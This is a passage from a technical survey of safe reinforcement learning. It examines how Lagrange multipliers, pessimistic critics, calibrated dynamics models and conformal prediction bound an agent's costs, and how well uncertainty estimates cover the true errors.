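CAL updates its multiplier from the critics' estimate. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) instead uses the measured costs of recent episodes, for robots that see only camera images. The paper reports that the critic's bias was large enough to prevent the agent from learning safe policies, and that standard techniques against such bias did not solve the problem. With measured costs, the agent learned to stay within the budget in nearly all six Safety Gym tasks.

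This works because the multiplier keeps rising as long as the measured cost is above the budget. If the critic underestimates the cost of every action by 10, the multiplier still settles only when the true average cost is 25. Adding an equal margin to every action would not change that level or the conservative critic's policy update. The margin does matter in CAL, because CAL's multiplier relies on the pessimistic estimate.

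However, the correction requires violations. If the multiplier starts at zero, then after $T$ updates without reaching zero again it is

$$\lambda_T = \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} (J_t - d),$$

where $J_t$ is the measured cost and $\eta$ the step size. Suppose that staying within the budget requires a multiplier of 1, that $\eta = 0.01$, and that each update uses one episode. The agent must then exceed the budget by a total of 100 before the multiplier is high enough, for example in ten episodes that cost 35 each. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes this as violation-triggered: the penalty stays at zero until the average cost exceeds the budget, and it can lag behind changes in the policy if cost estimates arrive late.

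A higher learning rate for the multiplier reduces the excess cost needed to raise it, but can make training unstable. In a task with a four-legged robot, Hogewind and colleagues found that the average cost was slightly above the limit until they tripled this learning rate, which reduced both cost and reward. A designer can also start with a high multiplier, but choosing its value requires knowing roughly how strong the penalty must be.

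The correction also applies only to the average. If the critic predicts zero cost for every action near the unvisited corridor, multiplying these predictions by a larger $\lambda$ still gives zero. The agent might become more careful around known hazards and still enter the corridor. Measured costs can correct the overall level of the estimates, but the critic has to learn where the danger lies from accidents or some other source.

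### Choosing k by trial

The ablations show that $k$ affects safety, but the method does not determine its value. Wu and colleagues used 0.5 for all tasks except PointPush1, where they used 0.8. The published code, *CAL* on GitHub, instead sets $k$ to 0 for Humanoid, a simulated walking figure, and makes the critics' training pessimistic, because the developers found this more effective. It also uses eight critics for the robots with speed limits, rather than the four reported in the paper.

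Handling the Lagrange multiplier involves similar choices. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) notes that several Lagrangian methods in OmniSafe, a widely used software library, rely on "heavily tuned heuristics" without theoretical support.

In a simulator, such tuning takes only computing time. In a real environment, it means running the agent with values that turn out to be too low, so the agent commits violations before the designer knows which margin would have prevented them. On CarButton1, each of Wu and colleagues' runs lasted 150,000 steps. Testing the five values of $k$ once each therefore takes 750,000 steps, 600,000 of them with settings that the designer then rejects. One of these settings is $k = 0$, with which the agent never learned to stay within the limit.

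Confirming that a value is safe also takes many episodes. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of episodes end in an accident, the designer needs about 300 accident-free episodes, or about 3,000 for a limit of 0.1%. If the policy keeps learning during these episodes, the earlier ones are weaker evidence about the current policy.

Choosing the best of several values of $k$ brings back the selection effect. If five values are equally safe, and each measured cost has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest measurement is on average 1.16 too low. The designer then has to test the chosen value on new episodes to learn its actual cost.

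A designer can avoid some of this by choosing $k$ in a simulator or on a similar task. In the paper, $k = 0.5$ worked on most of the tasks, which suggests that a value can carry over between similar simulations. But it carries over only if the ratio of disagreement to error is about the same in the new environment, and the exceptions for PointPush1 and Humanoid show that a designer cannot assume this. Another option is to start with a high $k$ and lower it gradually, so that the first mistakes reduce reward instead of safety, but this fails where the critics agree on a wrong estimate.

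## Learned dynamics models that are assumed to be calibrated

To justify a value of $k$, a designer has to compare cost estimates with true cost values, which nobody observes directly. A dynamics model predicts the next state, which the agent observes. A program can use the model to simulate a policy step by step and add up the costs. It can also assume a pessimistic next state for each action, and every new transition tests the predictions that this assumption relies on.

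Methods of this kind usually describe the environment as

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) + \omega_t,$$

where $f$ is an unknown function and $\omega_t$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma_\omega$. From the transitions of the first $n$ episodes, the program learns a best guess $\mu_n(s,a)$ of $f$ and an uncertainty $\sigma_n(s,a)$ about that guess. It can then use the uncertainty in either of two ways:

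- *Worst case.* Among all functions within $\beta\sigma_n$ of $\mu_n$, find the one under which the policy costs most, and compare that cost with the budget.
- *Penalty.* Simulate the policy with $\mu_n$ alone, but count each step as costing $c + \lambda\|\sigma_n\|$.

The worst case follows directly from the error bound, but no program can search through infinitely many functions. Computing the penalty takes only one simulation, but $\lambda$ has to be large enough to cover all the later consequences of a wrong prediction.

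### How a one-step error grows

Suppose each one-step prediction of a robot's position adds 1 cm of error, and the dynamics multiply the existing error by a factor $L$ at every step. The error $e_n$ after $n$ steps then follows $e_{n+1} = L e_n + 1$ cm.

| Factor $L$ | Error after 10 steps | Error after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 cm | 9.9 cm |
| 1.0 | 10 cm | 50 cm |
| 1.1 | 15.9 cm | 11.6 m |

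A controller that steers back towards the planned path can bring $L$ below 1, while a falling pole has an $L$ above 1. A model with enough one-step accuracy for one machine can therefore be useless for another, even at the same accuracy. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in their survey *Towards Safe World Models* that optimization can favor actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. This is the selection effect from the previous section, applied to simulated trajectories.

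Random noise makes the effect on expected cost less extreme. If the noise is much larger than the model's error, the real and the simulated next state have nearly the same distribution. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, use this to bound the error in a policy's expected cost. If each of $T$ steps costs at most 1 and each prediction is off by at most $\varepsilon$, their bound becomes

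$$|\hat{J}_C - J_C| \le T^2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma_\omega}.$$

One factor $T$ is the number of steps at which a prediction can be wrong, and the other is the most cost that a single wrong prediction can add afterwards. If $\varepsilon$ is 1% of the noise, the bound is 1 for $T = 10$, where the highest possible cost is 10. For $T = 100$, the bound and the highest possible cost are both 100, so the bound is uninformative.

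### A penalty adjusted from observed costs

Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, derive a valid penalty for problems with $S$ states and $A$ actions. If each step costs at most 1, the penalty is

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,u(s,a), \qquad u(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{S}{8\,n(s,a)}\ln\frac{4SA}{\delta}},$$

where $n(s,a)$ counts visits. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy that meets the budget with this penalty also meets it in reality. A slightly larger penalty extends the guarantee to all the policies found during training.

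For an 8-by-8 grid with four actions, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the formula gives $u = 9.6/\sqrt{n}$. After 10,000 visits to a state-action pair, the penalty is still 9.5 per step, although no step can really cost more than 1. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the planning problem may then have no solution. They therefore use $u = \kappa/\sqrt{n}$ and adjust $\kappa$ after each episode:

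$$\kappa \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \kappa + \alpha\,(J_C - d)\big).$$

Ma and colleagues tested this rule on 100 random 8-by-8 grids. It never produced a policy over the cost limit, while every fixed $\kappa$ they tried, from 0 to 0.1, did at least once. They take this to confirm their theorem, but the theorem covers the full penalty, not a tuned $\kappa$. The program could also apparently compute each policy's expected cost exactly in the grids, whereas in larger tasks it has to estimate that cost from a single episode.

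The rule lowers $\kappa$ whenever the cost is under the limit, so the agent becomes less cautious until the cost reaches the limit or $\kappa$ reaches zero. Like a Lagrange multiplier updated from measured costs, the rule raises the penalty only after a violation.

For robots with continuous states, the penalty is the largest noise level that any network in an ensemble predicts. This mainly measures aleatoric uncertainty, so it has the same weakness in unvisited regions as the distributional critics. For camera images, Ma and colleagues use ensemble disagreement instead.

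In the HalfCheetah task, the adaptive method exceeded the speed-related cost limit in an average of 1.7 of 100 training episodes. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier needed 1,000 episodes to earn a similar reward and exceeded the limit in 108 of them. In a racing game with a cost limit of zero, where any skid is a violation, the adaptive method violated the limit in about 93 of 200 episodes, compared with 172 for FOCOPS, a constrained method without a dynamics model. These results suggest that the adaptive method can learn with fewer violations, partly because it needs less data, but the guarantee of zero violations from the grid does not extend to these tasks.

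### If the model is calibrated, every episode is safe

Wendl and colleagues assume calibration to prove safety for continuous states. In each episode, their model defines a band $\mu_n \pm \beta_n\sigma_n$. They call the model well-calibrated if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true function $f$ lies within the band for every state and action in every episode.

A band that held with probability 99.9% at each step, independently of the other steps, would hold throughout a 1,000-step episode only 37% of the time.

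The safety theorem makes four further assumptions:

1. The noise is Gaussian, with the same variance everywhere.
2. The dynamics, reward and cost have known Lipschitz constants.
3. Each component of $f$ has a norm of at most a known $B$, as in SafeOpt.
4. The designer supplies a prior policy that meets the budget under every model the agent initially considers plausible.

The third assumption allows a Gaussian process to provide a well-calibrated model. The prior policy, which a designer might obtain from a simulator or recorded data, replaces SafeOpt's starting set.

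Their algorithm, SOOPER, learns a new policy and screens its actions with the cumulative-cost filter from the background section. The filter's pessimistic estimate, $\bar{Q}_C(s_t,a_t)$, is for the cost of taking action $a_t$ once and then following the *prior* policy. The agent takes the action only if

$$\sum_{\tau < t}\gamma^\tau c_\tau + \gamma^t\,\bar{Q}_C(s_t,a_t) < d.$$

The agent switches to the prior policy for the rest of the episode if the cost so far plus the pessimistic estimate for the next action exceeds the budget. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that the budget is 25, the cost so far is 10, and the pessimistic estimate for the next action is 12. The sum is 22, so the agent takes the action. If the sum for the following action is 26, the agent switches. The expected total stays within the budget because the previous check already included the cost of switching at this point.

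The program therefore only has to bound the cost of a fixed, cautious policy from whatever state the new policy has reached. It never has to estimate the long-term cost of the new policy, which changes throughout training. If the model is calibrated, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, $\bar{Q}_C$ is an upper bound on the cautious policy's cost, a safe fallback always exists, and the expected cost of every episode is within the budget.

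### The size of the penalty in the proof

To compute $\bar{Q}_C$, Wendl and colleagues replace the worst case with a penalty of $\lambda\|\sigma_n\|$ per step. Their proof requires

$$\lambda = \bar{C}\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_S})\,\beta_N}{\sigma_\omega},$$

where $d_S$ is the number of state dimensions, $\beta_N$ is the multiplier of the band in the last episode, and $\bar{C}$ is the larger of the maximum cost per step and a limit on the kernel. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $d_S = 4$, $\beta_N = 2$ and $\bar{C} = 1$, $\lambda$ is $594/\sigma_\omega$.

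If the model's uncertainty is 1% of the noise at every step, the penalty is 5.94 per step and 594 in total after discounting, although the real discounted cost cannot exceed 100. To keep the total penalty below a budget of 25, the uncertainty would have to be under 0.042% of the noise. Learning each transition separately by averaging observations would take over five million visits to each state-action pair. A smooth model needs fewer because it can learn from neighboring states, but in this example the proof still requires the same precision before the agent may depart from the prior policy for long.

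### What the experiments use instead

In the experiments, an ensemble of neural networks predicts the next state, and $\sigma_n$ is the standard deviation of their predictions. The program also learns the cost function, and the designer chooses $\lambda$. Wendl and colleagues describe the resulting uncertainty estimates as reliable in practice, but the experiments they refer to measure rewards and costs, not how often the band contains the true value. They mention that a designer could recalibrate a model after training, but the implementation they describe does not do this.

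Even if the ensemble were perfectly calibrated, the theorem would apply only if the chosen $\lambda$ were at least as large as the formula requires. Some tasks also break the smoothness assumption. In Safety Gym navigation, the cost jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard zone, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. For learned costs, the extended proof also requires the cost function to have a bounded norm, which no function with such a jump can have if the kernel is continuous.

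Nevertheless, the agents behaved safely in experiments. Wendl and colleagues trained prior policies in simulators with altered dynamics, such as a different pole length, and then continued training on the true dynamics. In all five tasks, the average cost stayed within the budget throughout training. They also trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three obstacles. Over five training runs, the car roughly doubled the prior policy's reward while its average cost stayed within the limit.

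These are strong results, but they could be due to a cautious prior policy and a generous $\lambda$ making up for an overconfident ensemble, rather than to an accurate error band. In another test, Wendl and colleagues disturbed the actions with uniform noise of up to 0.25, on a scale from $-1$ to 1. The agents stayed within the budget even though this noise is neither Gaussian nor simply added to the next state. Wendl and colleagues say this works as long as the prior policy is conservative enough. The penalty does contribute, since larger values of $\lambda$ made compliance more reliable in a test with a pole on a cart.

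### ActSafe and its warm-up period

*ActSafe* uses the same definition of a well-calibrated model and nearly the same assumptions, but starts with a set of safe policies instead of a single one. It applies pessimism to the new policy itself, which must meet the budget under every plausible model. The paper proves that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, all the policies the agent runs are safe.

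The agent first explores for a number of episodes, choosing safe policies that lead to states where the model is uncertain, and then pursues reward. The number of episodes that guarantees near-optimal reward grows with $T^6/\epsilon^2$, where $T$ is the number of steps per episode and $\epsilon$ is the acceptable loss of reward. For episodes of 1,000 steps and a loss of 10, this expression is $10^{16}$. SOOPER avoids a separate exploration phase by pursuing reward and information together.

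As and colleagues tested a version with Gaussian processes on a pendulum and a pole mounted on a cart. It incurred no cost in ten episodes of exploration, whereas a version that planned with only the best guess did incur cost. This comparison isolates the effect of pessimism. Even with Gaussian processes, the program approximated the worst case by taking the highest cost among a limited number of simulated trajectories.

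For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues use an ensemble and treat its members as the set of plausible models. A handful of networks will practically never include the exact dynamics, so this set cannot be well-calibrated in the theorem's sense. In practice, the program adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the ensemble's disagreement. As and colleagues cite a result that a suitable $\lambda$ makes the estimate pessimistic, but treat $\lambda$ as a setting to tune.

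They also state that an agent whose networks start with random weights cannot realistically be safe without prior knowledge. Each training run therefore begins with 200,000 steps (200 episodes, or 4% of the run) in which violations don't count. This would be reasonable where early violations do no harm, but the theorem doesn't include such a phase. After those steps, the agent had far fewer violations than the methods it was compared with, though not zero.

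In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a newer paper from the same research group, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) also use a finite set of dynamics models. They sample the models and require a policy to meet the constraints under all of them. They prove safety with high probability under regularity conditions, and offer a version with deep ensembles for larger problems.

### Reachable sets from network ensembles

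Budgets on expected cost allow occasional accidents. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, aim to keep every state within fixed limits, for example a cart within its track. Before each action, their filter, UPSi, does the following:

1. It searches for a sequence of actions that begins as close as possible to the agent's proposed action.
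2. For each step of the sequence, it computes a region that should contain every state the system could reach.
3. It accepts the sequence only if all these regions lie within the limits and the last one lies where a known controller can keep the system safe.
4. It also requires the model to be sufficiently certain throughout these regions.
5. It executes the first action and repeats the procedure at the next step.

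Each network in the ensemble predicts a mean and a noise variance. UPSi measures certainty by the share of the total variance that is due to noise:

$$G = \frac{\text{noise variance}}{\text{noise variance} + \text{variance between networks}}.$$

$G$ is 0.8 when the noise variance is 0.04 and the variance between networks is 0.01. The model counts as certain if the average of $G$ over all state dimensions is above a threshold the designer chooses.

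The regions are ellipsoids around the predicted path. In one dimension, their radius follows

$$r_{n+1} = |F|\,r_n + r_{\text{noise}} + e(r_n),$$

where $F$ is the factor by which the dynamics stretch a small deviation, $r_{\text{noise}}$ covers the noise of one step, and $e(r_n)$ covers the error of treating curved dynamics as straight. Without the last term, this is the growth formula from the table above. A feedback controller can reduce $F$ and so keep the regions small.

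Frauenknecht and colleagues call the construction rigorous because they prove that the regions contain all reachable states. The proof assumes that, wherever the model counts as certain, the networks' mean prediction is exactly right and they do not underestimate the noise. It also requires known limits on how quickly the slope of the dynamics and the noise level change. Disagreement between the networks determines whether the model counts as certain but does not enlarge the regions.

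The method is therefore especially vulnerable to errors that the networks share. If every network makes the same prediction that a drone will stop 1 m earlier than it does, the variance between them is zero and $G$ is 1. UPSi then treats the model as fully certain and adds no margin for the error. Frauenknecht and colleagues argue that if the networks are flexible enough, the mean prediction is typically accurate in regions where the model is certain. But networks that are flexible enough to represent the true dynamics can still agree on a wrong prediction.

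To test the regions, they simulated a cart with a pole 100,000 times, and the trajectories stayed inside. They assumed that the required constants were known and that the model was in its certain set. The result supports the calculation of the regions but does not test whether the networks are accurate when they agree.

The training experiments use a simpler calculation that omits the term $e(r_n)$ and the feedback controller, and they let the filter relax its constraints when it finds no solution. Frauenknecht and colleagues acknowledge that these changes "break the formal guarantees". In tests with a pendulum, a cart with a pole and a drone, each with eight random seeds, UPSi had fewer violations than an earlier ensemble-based filter that lacks the certainty requirement. It earned about as much reward as an unfiltered agent. The improvement was larger for the cart and the drone, which Frauenknecht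 and colleagues think is likely due to the certainty requirement.

### Checking the calibration premise

A guarantee that depends on calibration is still useful because it narrows the possible causes of failure. Under SOOPER's theorem, if the other assumptions hold and $\lambda$ has the required size, a policy can be unsafe only if the true dynamics leave the band somewhere. The designer does not have to analyze how errors spread through bootstrapped targets or how policy training exploits them, because the proof covers every policy.

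The calibration assumption is also easier to test than a bound on cumulative cost. After each step, the program can compare the observed next state with the predicted band, widened to allow for noise. A robot controlled at 60 Hz, like Wendl and colleagues' race car, provides 3,600 such comparisons per minute, even if no accident occurs. The experiments with neural networks described above mainly report rewards, costs and violations rather than these comparisons.

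However, these comparisons cover only states the agent has visited, while the decision to enter a new region depends on predictions for states it has not visited. Suppose the race car has driven only on dry floor, where it stops within 1 m. The networks may all predict the same 1 m for a wet patch on the far side of the room, where the car needs 2 m. $\bar{Q}_C$ could then be too low for a route across the patch, even if the band contains every next state recorded so far.

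Exploration does not reliably find such errors before they lead to unsafe behavior. SOOPER and *ActSafe* both reward the agent for visiting states where the networks disagree. The networks agree on the wet patch, so the agent has no special reason to approach it slowly or collect data there.

A designer can run a more relevant test by withholding all the data from one part of the room, training the ensemble on the rest, and counting how often its band contains the withheld next states. This measures coverage in a region the networks were not trained on, but someone must already have driven there safely to collect the data.

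## How well the uncertainty matches real errors

A test with withheld data measures coverage for one-step predictions, in places where someone has already driven safely. A safe agent needs cost bounds that hold for the actions it is about to take, and bounds can do well in many tests without meeting that requirement. Papers on deep reinforcement learning use the word "calibration" for at least four properties:

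- *Ranking:* the uncertainty is larger where the error is larger.
- *Average coverage:* of the bounds with a stated confidence of 95%, about 95% hold.
- *Coverage near hazards:* about 95% also hold among the rare dangerous states alone.
- *Coverage at chosen actions:* about 95% also hold among the actions that the policy selects.

Bethell and colleagues' reliability curve, for instance, is evidence of ranking only. Bounds with good average coverage can still fail near hazards. Wendl and colleagues' theorem assumes that the bounds hold everywhere at once, which is stronger than all four. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) describes the $k$ in "mean plus $k$ standard deviations" as controlling the confidence level, but finding the level for a given $k$ requires a comparison with true costs.

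### Why the chosen action is the likeliest to have a bad bound

Suppose an agent can choose among 20 actions, and each has an upper bound on its cost that holds with probability 0.95, independently of the others. All 20 bounds hold with probability $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$, so about 64% of the time at least one is too low. A policy that minimizes estimated cost tends to choose an action whose bound is too low.

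The policy picks the action with the lowest bound. If all actions have the same true cost, it therefore picks one whose bound is below that cost whenever such an action exists. The table assumes bounds of the form estimate plus $k\sigma$ and independent normal errors whose standard deviation $\sigma$ the agent knows exactly.

| Number of actions | Coverage at the chosen action with k = 1.64 | k needed for 95% |
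|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1.64 |
| 5 | 77% | 2.32 |
| 20 | 36% | 2.80 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 3.28 |

The required $k$ grows slowly, so a designer who knew $\sigma$ could offset the selection effect with a moderate increase in $k$. An error in $\sigma$ matters more. If the real errors are twice as large as $\sigma$ indicates, the bound at the action chosen from 20 holds only 19% of the time, even with $k = 2.80$.

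The effect is weaker when one action clearly has the lowest cost or when the errors are correlated, as they usually are for similar actions in a neural network. If all 20 actions have the same error, coverage at the chosen action returns to 95%, but in the other 5% of cases every bound is too low, so choosing a different action doesn't help.

Choosing among whole policies has the same problem. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if an agent picks the most ambitious policy that still looks safe, it favors policies whose risk it has underestimated.

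### What a coverage test costs

A coverage test for a cost critic has to estimate each true cost by repetition:

1. Freeze the policy and the critic.
2. Put the simulator in a chosen state and take a chosen action.
3. Follow the policy and add up the discounted costs.
4. Return to the same state and action many times, and average the totals.
5. Check whether this average is at or below the critic's bound.
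6. Do the same for many other state-action pairs, and count how often the bound holds.

To measure a coverage of about 95% to within two percentage points, the designer needs about 450 pairs. With 100 rollouts per pair and 500 steps per rollout, that is 22.5 million steps, or 150 times the length of one of Wu and colleagues' training runs on CarButton1. The next policy update changes the true costs, so the measurement is then out of date.

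Even 100 rollouts may be too few to check a bound. If the total cost varies between rollouts with a standard deviation of 20, the average of 100 rollouts has a standard error of 2, and a bound that is 1 above the true mean appears too low 31% of the time. Rare accidents can make a bound that is too low appear high enough. If an action leads to disaster once in 1,000 attempts, there is a 90% chance that 100 rollouts contain no disaster. On a real machine, the designer usually cannot return to exactly the same state to repeat the rollouts.

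*Structural-Test Geometry as an Inductive Bias for Partially Observable World Models* (2026) shows how quickly exact checks become impractical. It computes the true values exactly for two small problems, which have 94 and 128 possible states of knowledge. For CartPole, a simple pole-balancing task, it instead averages 30 rollouts per action, each at most 200 steps long, and treats the comparison as only descriptive.

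### Coverage in a river with 6 or 31 states

Zhu, Dong and Lam (2019), in *Efficient Inference and Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, measured coverage directly in a problem small enough to solve exactly. In RiverSwim, an agent moves along a row of states by swimming left or right, and earns rewards only at the two ends. From $n$ recorded steps, the program estimates the rewards and transition probabilities and computes the value of each action under the best policy. It then adds a 95% interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side. The squared standard errors are the diagonal entries of $\Sigma/n$, where

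$$\Sigma = (I - \gamma \tilde{P})^{-1}\, W^{-1}(D_R + D_Q)\,\big((I - \gamma \tilde{P})^{-1}\big)^\top.$$

$D_R$ contains the variance of the rewards, and $D_Q$ contains the variance from not knowing the next state. $W$ contains the share of steps spent on each state-action pair, so rarely tried actions get wider intervals. $\tilde{P}$ contains the transition probabilities under the best policy, and the outer matrices carry each error back to the earlier states that lead to it. The formula accounts for noise and the number of visits, which the spread of an ensemble does not. However, it is correct only in the limit of unlimited data, while DOPE's margin also holds for finite data.

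Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment 1,000 times with fresh data and counted how often the intervals contained the correct values. The same test of a deep critic would require 1,000 training runs.

With six states, coverage was 77% after 10,000 steps, 93% after 30,000 and 96% after 50,000. With 31 states, the program approximated the values by computing them for every third state, 11 in all, and interpolating linearly between them. The agent explored by swimming right with a fixed probability. The table shows the coverage of the action values, averaged over all states and actions, and of the start value, which is the value of the best policy averaged over 31 equally likely starting states.

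| Probability of swimming right | Quantity | 10⁴ steps | 10⁵ steps | 10⁶ steps | 10⁷ steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Action values | 23% | 55% | 92% | 95% |
| 0.80 | Start value | 1% | 35% | 94% | 94% |
| 0.85 | Action values | 53% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 0.85 | Start value | 80% | 94% | 95% | 94% |
| 0.90 | Action values | 31% | 49% | 67% | 75% |
| 0.90 | Start value | 25% | 30% | 28% | 29% |

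When the agent swam right 90% of the time, the nominal 95% interval for the start value contained the true value in fewer than a third of the experiments, and a thousand times more data made almost no difference. This is plausibly because such an agent rarely returns to the left end, so its estimates there rest on very few visits. All three cases used the same formula and river and differed only in exploration. Zhu and colleagues warn that coverage can be quite sensitive to how the agent explores.

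The start value matters for safety because its counterpart for costs is $J_C$, which an agent compares with its budget. In the worst case, a designer who checked only the average over all action values would have seen 75% and missed the 29%.

With interpolation, the theorem applies to the value that the interpolation would produce with unlimited data. The interval does not account for the difference between that value and the true one, so even 95% coverage does not guarantee that the interval contains the true value 95% of the time. A neural network has a similar error wherever it cannot represent the true costs.

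Zhu and colleagues also extend their theory to problems with a cost budget, but the extension covers only the error in the reward that the best policy earns, not whether the resulting policy meets its budget.

### Deep value functions: ranking without coverage

Few studies measure coverage for deep cost critics. The safety papers discussed so far mostly check related properties. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* tests critics against their own later predictions, and Wu and colleagues compare only averages on Hopper and PointButton2. Recent work on the uncertainty of reward values is more informative, but it mainly tests ranking.

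Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, replace an ensemble with a learning problem whose answer they know. They take a fixed network $g$ with random weights and define an artificial reward,

$$r_g = g(s,a) - \gamma\, g(s',a').$$

By construction, $g$ is exactly the value function for this reward. A second network $u$ is trained to predict $g$ by bootstrapping from the recorded transitions, and the squared difference $(u-g)^2$ is the uncertainty estimate. Suppose the data contains only action $a$, but the policy would choose action $b$ in the third state. No data corrects $u$ for that choice, and bootstrapping passes the error back to the first two states. The uncertainty estimate is therefore high even for a familiar action if it leads to an unfamiliar one later, and a cost critic needs to detect such cases.

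For infinitely wide networks, Zanger and colleagues prove that half this squared difference equals, on average, the variance of an ensemble of value networks with different initial weights. Like the ensemble's variance, the method's uncertainty would therefore be the same for a fixed policy and fixed transitions, whether the recorded outcomes were harmless or disastrous.

The experiments use GoToDoor, a grid world in which the agent must open a door of a given color. The recorded data comes from a policy that is generally skilled but fails systematically at some tasks, such as opening doors on the north wall. At the start of an episode, the agent may reject the tasks it is most uncertain about and must then attempt one of the others. The table gives the average reward on the smallest and largest grids.

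| Method | Grid size 5 | Grid size 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random rejection | 5.50 | 3.39 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 8.69 | 4.64 |
| Ensemble of 15 | 10.50 | 6.09 |
| Ensemble of 35 | 10.58 | 6.53 |
| Random network distillation | 3.94 | 2.25 |
| Universal Value-Function Uncertainties | 10.54 | 6.72 |

The new method matched an ensemble of 35 networks with much less computation. Random network distillation, which measures only how unfamiliar the current situation is, did worse than random rejection. This supports using an uncertainty measure that accounts for future situations. However, the agent uses the uncertainty only to decide which tasks to reject. Multiplying every value by 10 would therefore leave the rejections and scores unchanged, but it would greatly change the coverage of a bound that used those values as its margin.

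Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, compare value estimates with repeated rollouts. They froze partly trained policies for two simulated machines, a pole on a cart and a running robot, and trained only the value networks. For each machine, they ran 16 rollouts of up to 2,500 steps from each of 120 states. This took up to 4.8 million steps, more than twice the two million they used for training.

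Diaz-Bone and colleagues' new training rule bootstraps the reward and the uncertainty separately. With this rule, the uncertainty matched the size of the error more closely on the cart, and also on the running robot with the smoother of the random priors they tried. Value estimates were still poor in some rarely visited regions, and the researchers state that their uncertainty bands are not calibrated confidence intervals. They report correlations and the detection of unfamiliar states, but not coverage.

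Their tests on eight ordinary regression data sets suggest that even ranking points by uncertainty combines two different abilities, recognizing unfamiliar inputs and predicting how large the error will be. They withheld the middle third of the data along one input variable, then scored each method by the probability that it gave a badly predicted point from this gap a higher uncertainty than a familiar point. An ensemble whose members used a rapidly varying random prior scored 0.84, against 0.73 for a plain ensemble. But the correlation between uncertainty and error was lower for the ensemble with the prior, at 0.18, than for the plain one, at 0.30.

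### Recalibration and conformal prediction

If an uncertainty ranks errors well but has the wrong scale, a designer can correct the scale afterwards. For each case in a held-out set, the designer subtracts the estimate from the true cost and divides by $\sigma$. A high percentile of these ratios gives a value of $k$ that would have covered most of the held-out cases. For the five critics in the running example, the ratio is about 7.

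Conformal prediction adds a guarantee to this procedure. If there are 99 held-out ratios, the designer can use the 90th smallest as $k$. When the next case is of the same kind as the held-out cases, its ratio is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the bound holds. This guarantee requires no kernel, norm limit or assumption about the network. It applies even if the critic is bad, although the margins are then large.

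The guarantee concerns average coverage, so failures can still be concentrated near hazards. It also applies to whichever quantity the held-out cases record. Estimating each true expected cost takes many rollouts. Single-episode costs are easier to collect, but a valid upper bound on them can be below the mean. If 95% of episodes have zero cost and 5% have a cost of 100, an upper bound of 0 holds in 95% of episodes, although the expected cost is 5.

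In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025) apply the method to the total reward of single episodes under a fixed policy. Because recorded episodes end too early to show the full discounted total, they add up $k$ observed rewards and sample the rest from a distributional critic. In 50 repetitions on two small problems, intervals read directly from the critic's quantiles covered less than the nominal 90% of cases, while the conformal intervals covered close to 90%. This is direct evidence that learned quantiles can be overconfident and that held-out data can correct them.

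Their theorem shows why the correction is harder over long horizons. Apart from errors in reweighting the data, it lowers the guaranteed coverage by

$$\sqrt{2L\gamma^k\, \bar{W}_1},$$

where $L$ is the highest value of the probability density of the total reward and $\bar{W}_1$ is the largest error of the learned distribution in any state. Suppose the totals are normal with a standard deviation of 10 and the learned distribution is off by 1. With $k = 5$ and $\gamma = 0.8$, as in the tests, the guarantee falls from 90% to 74%. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it falls to 62%, and to limit the loss to five percentage points the program would need 345 observed rewards. The theorem also requires a finite $L$, which does not exist for costs that are exactly zero in many episodes.

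### UNIQ: a conformal threshold on the wrong error

Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, uses conformal prediction to decide how cautious an offline agent should be in each state. The method builds on implicit Q-learning, in which a setting $\tau$ determines how optimistically the value network interprets the recorded data. UNIQ adjusts $\tau$ from state to state:

1. The program sets aside 20% of the recorded transitions and trains a small ensemble of value networks on the rest.
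2. For each transition set aside, it computes the residual $|r + \gamma \bar{V}(s') - \bar{V}(s)|$, where $\bar{V}$ is the ensemble's average.
3. It sorts the residuals and takes a high one, $\hat{q}$, as the threshold.
4. It divides the ensemble's standard deviation in each state by the threshold, $u(s) = \sigma(s)/\hat{q}$.
5. It lowers $\tau$, and so becomes more cautious, where $u$ is high.

The conformal guarantee covers the residual in step 2, not the error in the value estimate. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a new transition from the same data has a residual of at most $\hat{q}$. As in the running example, a network's prediction can be consistent with its prediction one step later and still be far from the true value. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a residual of 0.1 at every step can add up to an error of 10.

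Step 4 then divides every $\sigma(s)$ by the same number, which does not change the ranking of the states. Upadhyay says that the division provides no guarantee for individual states, yet the paper includes a proposition that $u$ exceeds 1 with probability at most $\delta$ for states like those in the data. The proof applies the guarantee for residuals to $\sigma$ on the grounds that both tend to be small in familiar states, but that does not make the guarantee hold for $\sigma$. For example, if all residuals are below 1 and the ensemble's standard deviation is 3 everywhere, $u$ exceeds 1 in every state.

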